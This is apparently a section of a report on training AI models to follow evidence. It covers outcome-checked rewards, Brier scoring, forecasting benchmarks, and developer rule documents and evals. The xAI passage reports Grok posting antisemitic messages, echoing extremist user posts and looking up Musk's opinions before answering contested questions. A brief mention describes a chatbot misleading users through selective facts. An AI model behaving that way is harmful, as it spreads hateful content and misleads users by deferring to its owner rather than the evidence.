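LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Predictor. Its research page lists the theory and related experiments on existing models, but no test of the system itself. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing to train and evaluate its core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt from November 2026, reports plans to show the first working products in 2027. These products will first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems, and that use won't necessarily show how well the Predictor handles disputed claims.

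The full design starts from an untrained model because a pretrained one has already learned to imitate people. Fine-tuning an ordinary language model on converted records would take less compute, and Bengio and colleagues suggest it could give early evidence. Researchers could include invented claims with known histories of copying, as Metales and colleagues did in prompts, and test whether the model's answers depend on the number of studies or the number of articles.

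## Checking answers against outcomes, and written rules for disputed questions

Source labels and records of who said what are meant to help a model learn more from human writing. Developers can also train a model on results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a proof is valid, whether a program works or whether a predicted event happened.

### Rewarding answers that pass a check

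The training loop resembles majority-vote training, but the reward comes from a software check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the software checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. For code, the software runs the program on test cases. For mathematics, the model can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms.

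With this kind of reward, a correct answer can become the most common one even if it starts out rare. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a problem are correct and most of the others agree on the same mistake. Majority voting would push the correct share towards zero. If training rewards correct answers instead, the earlier formula for one round (with $\beta = 1$) raises their share to 13%, 28% and then 51% over three successive rounds.

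Training can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. In this example, 16 attempts at the problem would all be wrong 44% of the time, and the model would then learn nothing from them.

A check also covers only what someone specified. A program can pass every test and still fail in cases nobody tested, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### A question with no known answer

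A Hilbert space generalises ordinary space, with its lengths and angles, to any number of dimensions, including infinitely many. An operator is a rule that moves the points of such a space in a linear way. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself.

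On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no. An internal Claude research model had found an operator with no such subspace. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is only five pages long.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean version, which passed three proof checkers. The auditors also traced the definitions in the formal statement to check that it concerned Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class, so a proof about Banach spaces would have passed the checkers without settling the question.

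This result shows that a model can find a correct answer that its training text didn't contain. The text may even have supported the opposite answer, since the mathematician Per Enflo posted a preprint in 2023 arguing that the answer was yes. But mathematicians had no agreed answer, so the result didn't overturn a consensus.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier case, reported in August, in which a research version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros that fit the conjecture from 41.6% to 67.2%, and wrote a formal proof of the result.

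### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts extend this kind of checking to politics, economics and other subjects without formal proofs. A common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but reports $r$, it should expect a penalty of

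$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when $r = p$, so a forecaster does best by reporting its actual estimate of the probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Suppose most commentators give a government an 80% chance of losing an election, but a forecaster's evidence supports 30%. If the forecaster reports 30%, the expected penalty is 0.21. Repeating the popular 80% raises it to 0.46, and compromising at 55% raises it to 0.27.

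Luck can reverse this on a single question. If the government loses, the honest forecast gets a penalty of 0.49 and the popular one gets 0.04. But over 20 unrelated questions like this one, the honest forecaster would end up behind only about 0.5% of the time.

These figures assume that 30% is correct. If the commentators know something the forecaster doesn't and the real chance is 80%, the forecast of 30% has an expected penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for the popular forecast. A good forecaster therefore considers informed opinion when forming its estimate. The scoring rule only removes the incentive to report a number that differs from that estimate.

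The cross-entropy score used in pretraining is also a proper scoring rule. It pushed the model towards 97% for the copied claim because it measured how well the model predicted what articles would assert. A forecasting score depends on what happens, and a hundred copied articles don't change that.

Rewarding a model only for whether its answers are right wouldn't teach it to report honest probabilities. A model that gives an event a 30% chance would score best by always answering "no", without expressing any doubt.

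### How well models forecast

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes a system that searches the news and then makes forecasts. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on forecasting platforms. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's did slightly better than the crowd alone, which suggests that the system added some information the crowd's forecasts lacked.

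Models have since improved. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its regularly updated forecasting test, on which lower scores are better. After adjustment for question difficulty, GPT-4.5, then the best model, scored 0.101 and a group of expert human forecasters scored 0.081. From the trend in scores, the institute projected that models would match the experts around the end of 2026.

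Training on outcomes seems to help. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions. The model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's o1, and its probabilities were closer to how often events happened.

A good forecasting score doesn't prove that a model can resist a mistaken majority, because copying a well-informed market also earns a good score. A better test would use only questions on which the model and the crowd clearly disagreed. Because outcomes take time to arrive, researchers often test models on past events that happened after their training text ends. If the model can search, however, its results may include later articles that reveal the answer.

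### Questions without a check

It is less clear how much this training improves answers that nobody can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Such a gap could grow even if some skills carry over to open-ended tasks, as long as performance on verifiable tasks improves faster.

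Earlier experiments suggest that some skills learned on checkable problems carry over. Developers train extended reasoning largely on such problems, and it helped Qwen3-32B revise its conclusions after seeing contrary facts in *DERELAB*, though *DERELAB*'s puzzles also have definite answers. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, the reasoning model o3's advantage didn't extend to summaries, perhaps because deciding what to leave out is less like solving a mathematics problem.

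Developers have no way to check which account of a war's causes is right, so they cannot reward a model for giving it. For such questions, they rely on judges and on written rules about how the model should treat evidence and opinion.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and wants Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to".

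On political and social topics, Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Companies that build products on Claude can turn off its default of giving balanced views on controversial topics, for example to have it write one-sided arguments for debate practice.

Askell and Carlsmith argue for restraint as well as independence, because Claude talks to so many people that pushing its own views could have an outsized effect on society, including a "homogenization of views". They also say Claude should not create false impressions through selective emphasis, even if its statements are true. This rule would prohibit the behavior of the fact-selecting chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

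The main objection is that the model has to judge when it has good reason to disagree. If it treats a hundred copies of one claim as a hundred separate studies, it may contradict experts who are right. It may also treat a widely repeated claim as settled and omit other perspectives.

Training doesn't remove this dependence on the model's judgement. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the company uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data. If Claude misreads a rule, some of that data could repeat the misreading.

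### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. That version is organised around five values, including honesty and respect for people's ability to make their own decisions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out overlooked consequences, but the user still decides. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's summary of an earlier version, also asks models to help people make their own best decisions while "avoiding steering users with an agenda".

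A model can still question what a user believes. A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since replaced, gives the example of a user who believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. It recommends a sympathetic reply that also asks whether there were times when the newscasters mentioned nothing related. This in effect asks for the kind of disconfirming case that most of Wason's students failed to look for.

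Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case would be an expert consensus that rests on a few copied studies. A model that avoids steering people might describe both sides neutrally even when the evidence clearly favours one.

### xAI's instructions and Grokipedia

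xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has taken a more suspicious view of mainstream sources. In July 2025, its published instructions told its chatbot Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". They also told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if these were "well substantiated".

A reasonable argument for some suspicion is that journalists may share assumptions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than the number of articles suggests. But the instruction was to assume bias regardless of an outlet's record, and distrusting one group of sources doesn't make the alternatives more reliable.

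Grok's behaviour that month illustrates the difficulty. After it posted antisemitic messages on X, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims. The company blamed a code change that had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. Soon after, the programmer Simon Willison showed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI then told it to rely on "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

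xAI also planned to change the text that models learn from. In June 2025, Musk said that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain it on the result. His reason was that models trained on uncorrected data learn too much "garbage". That October, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok.

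Correcting errors before training is sensible, but a model can correct only the errors it recognises. If Grok shares a misconception with its sources, it will leave the mistake in place, and may also replace correct statements with false ones. Retraining on the result would reinforce both kinds of error, as happens when image networks learn from their own wrong labels. Outside checks, such as comparison with original data or review by people with different views, could catch some of these errors.

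Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia, but articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. Outside researchers rated those sources lower too, which matters because xAI could object that Wikipedia's editors are themselves biased. The comparison covers Grokipedia's first version and doesn't measure how many of its claims are true.

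### The US truth-seeking requirement

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the truth-seeking principle, models must prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

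The order states that people can't rely on a model that sacrifices accuracy to an ideological agenda. The first principle is hard to fault as a general standard for evidence. The main objection is that the government can influence what counts as truthful. The order takes a side in a political dispute by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models, and companies that want federal contracts have a reason to take the same side.

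The order covers only chatbots that the government buys. Guidance issued that December tells agencies to put the principles into contracts, but it relies largely on documents from suppliers and ways for users to report bad answers. It does not set a common test of whether a model follows the evidence.

### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI has published the most detailed test of its own rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

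| Model | Replies that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is large, although part of it may reflect changes to the Model Spec after the older models were trained. With this many conversations, the two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be due to chance. The top-scoring model was also the grader, so it may have missed mistakes that it would make itself. Guo and Wolfe did check the grading instructions against human judgements of sample replies.

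The test uses fewer than three conversations for each point, and these are simple, everyday requests, so the overall score is weak evidence of what a model does when strong evidence conflicts with common opinion. The test also predates the October 2026 version of the rules. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect that version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

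Experiments with prompt instructions give more direct evidence about weighing sources. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, an instruction to ignore repetition had too little effect, while in Shao and colleagues' tests, two strong models overapplied an instruction to count each source once. Training on a rule may work better than putting it in a prompt, but a developer would need to test for both failures.

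Such a test should include ordinary factual questions as well as requests for opinions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. People more often asked for information, such as where candidates stand on an issue, so a model's choice of facts could matter more than whether it declines to give an opinion.
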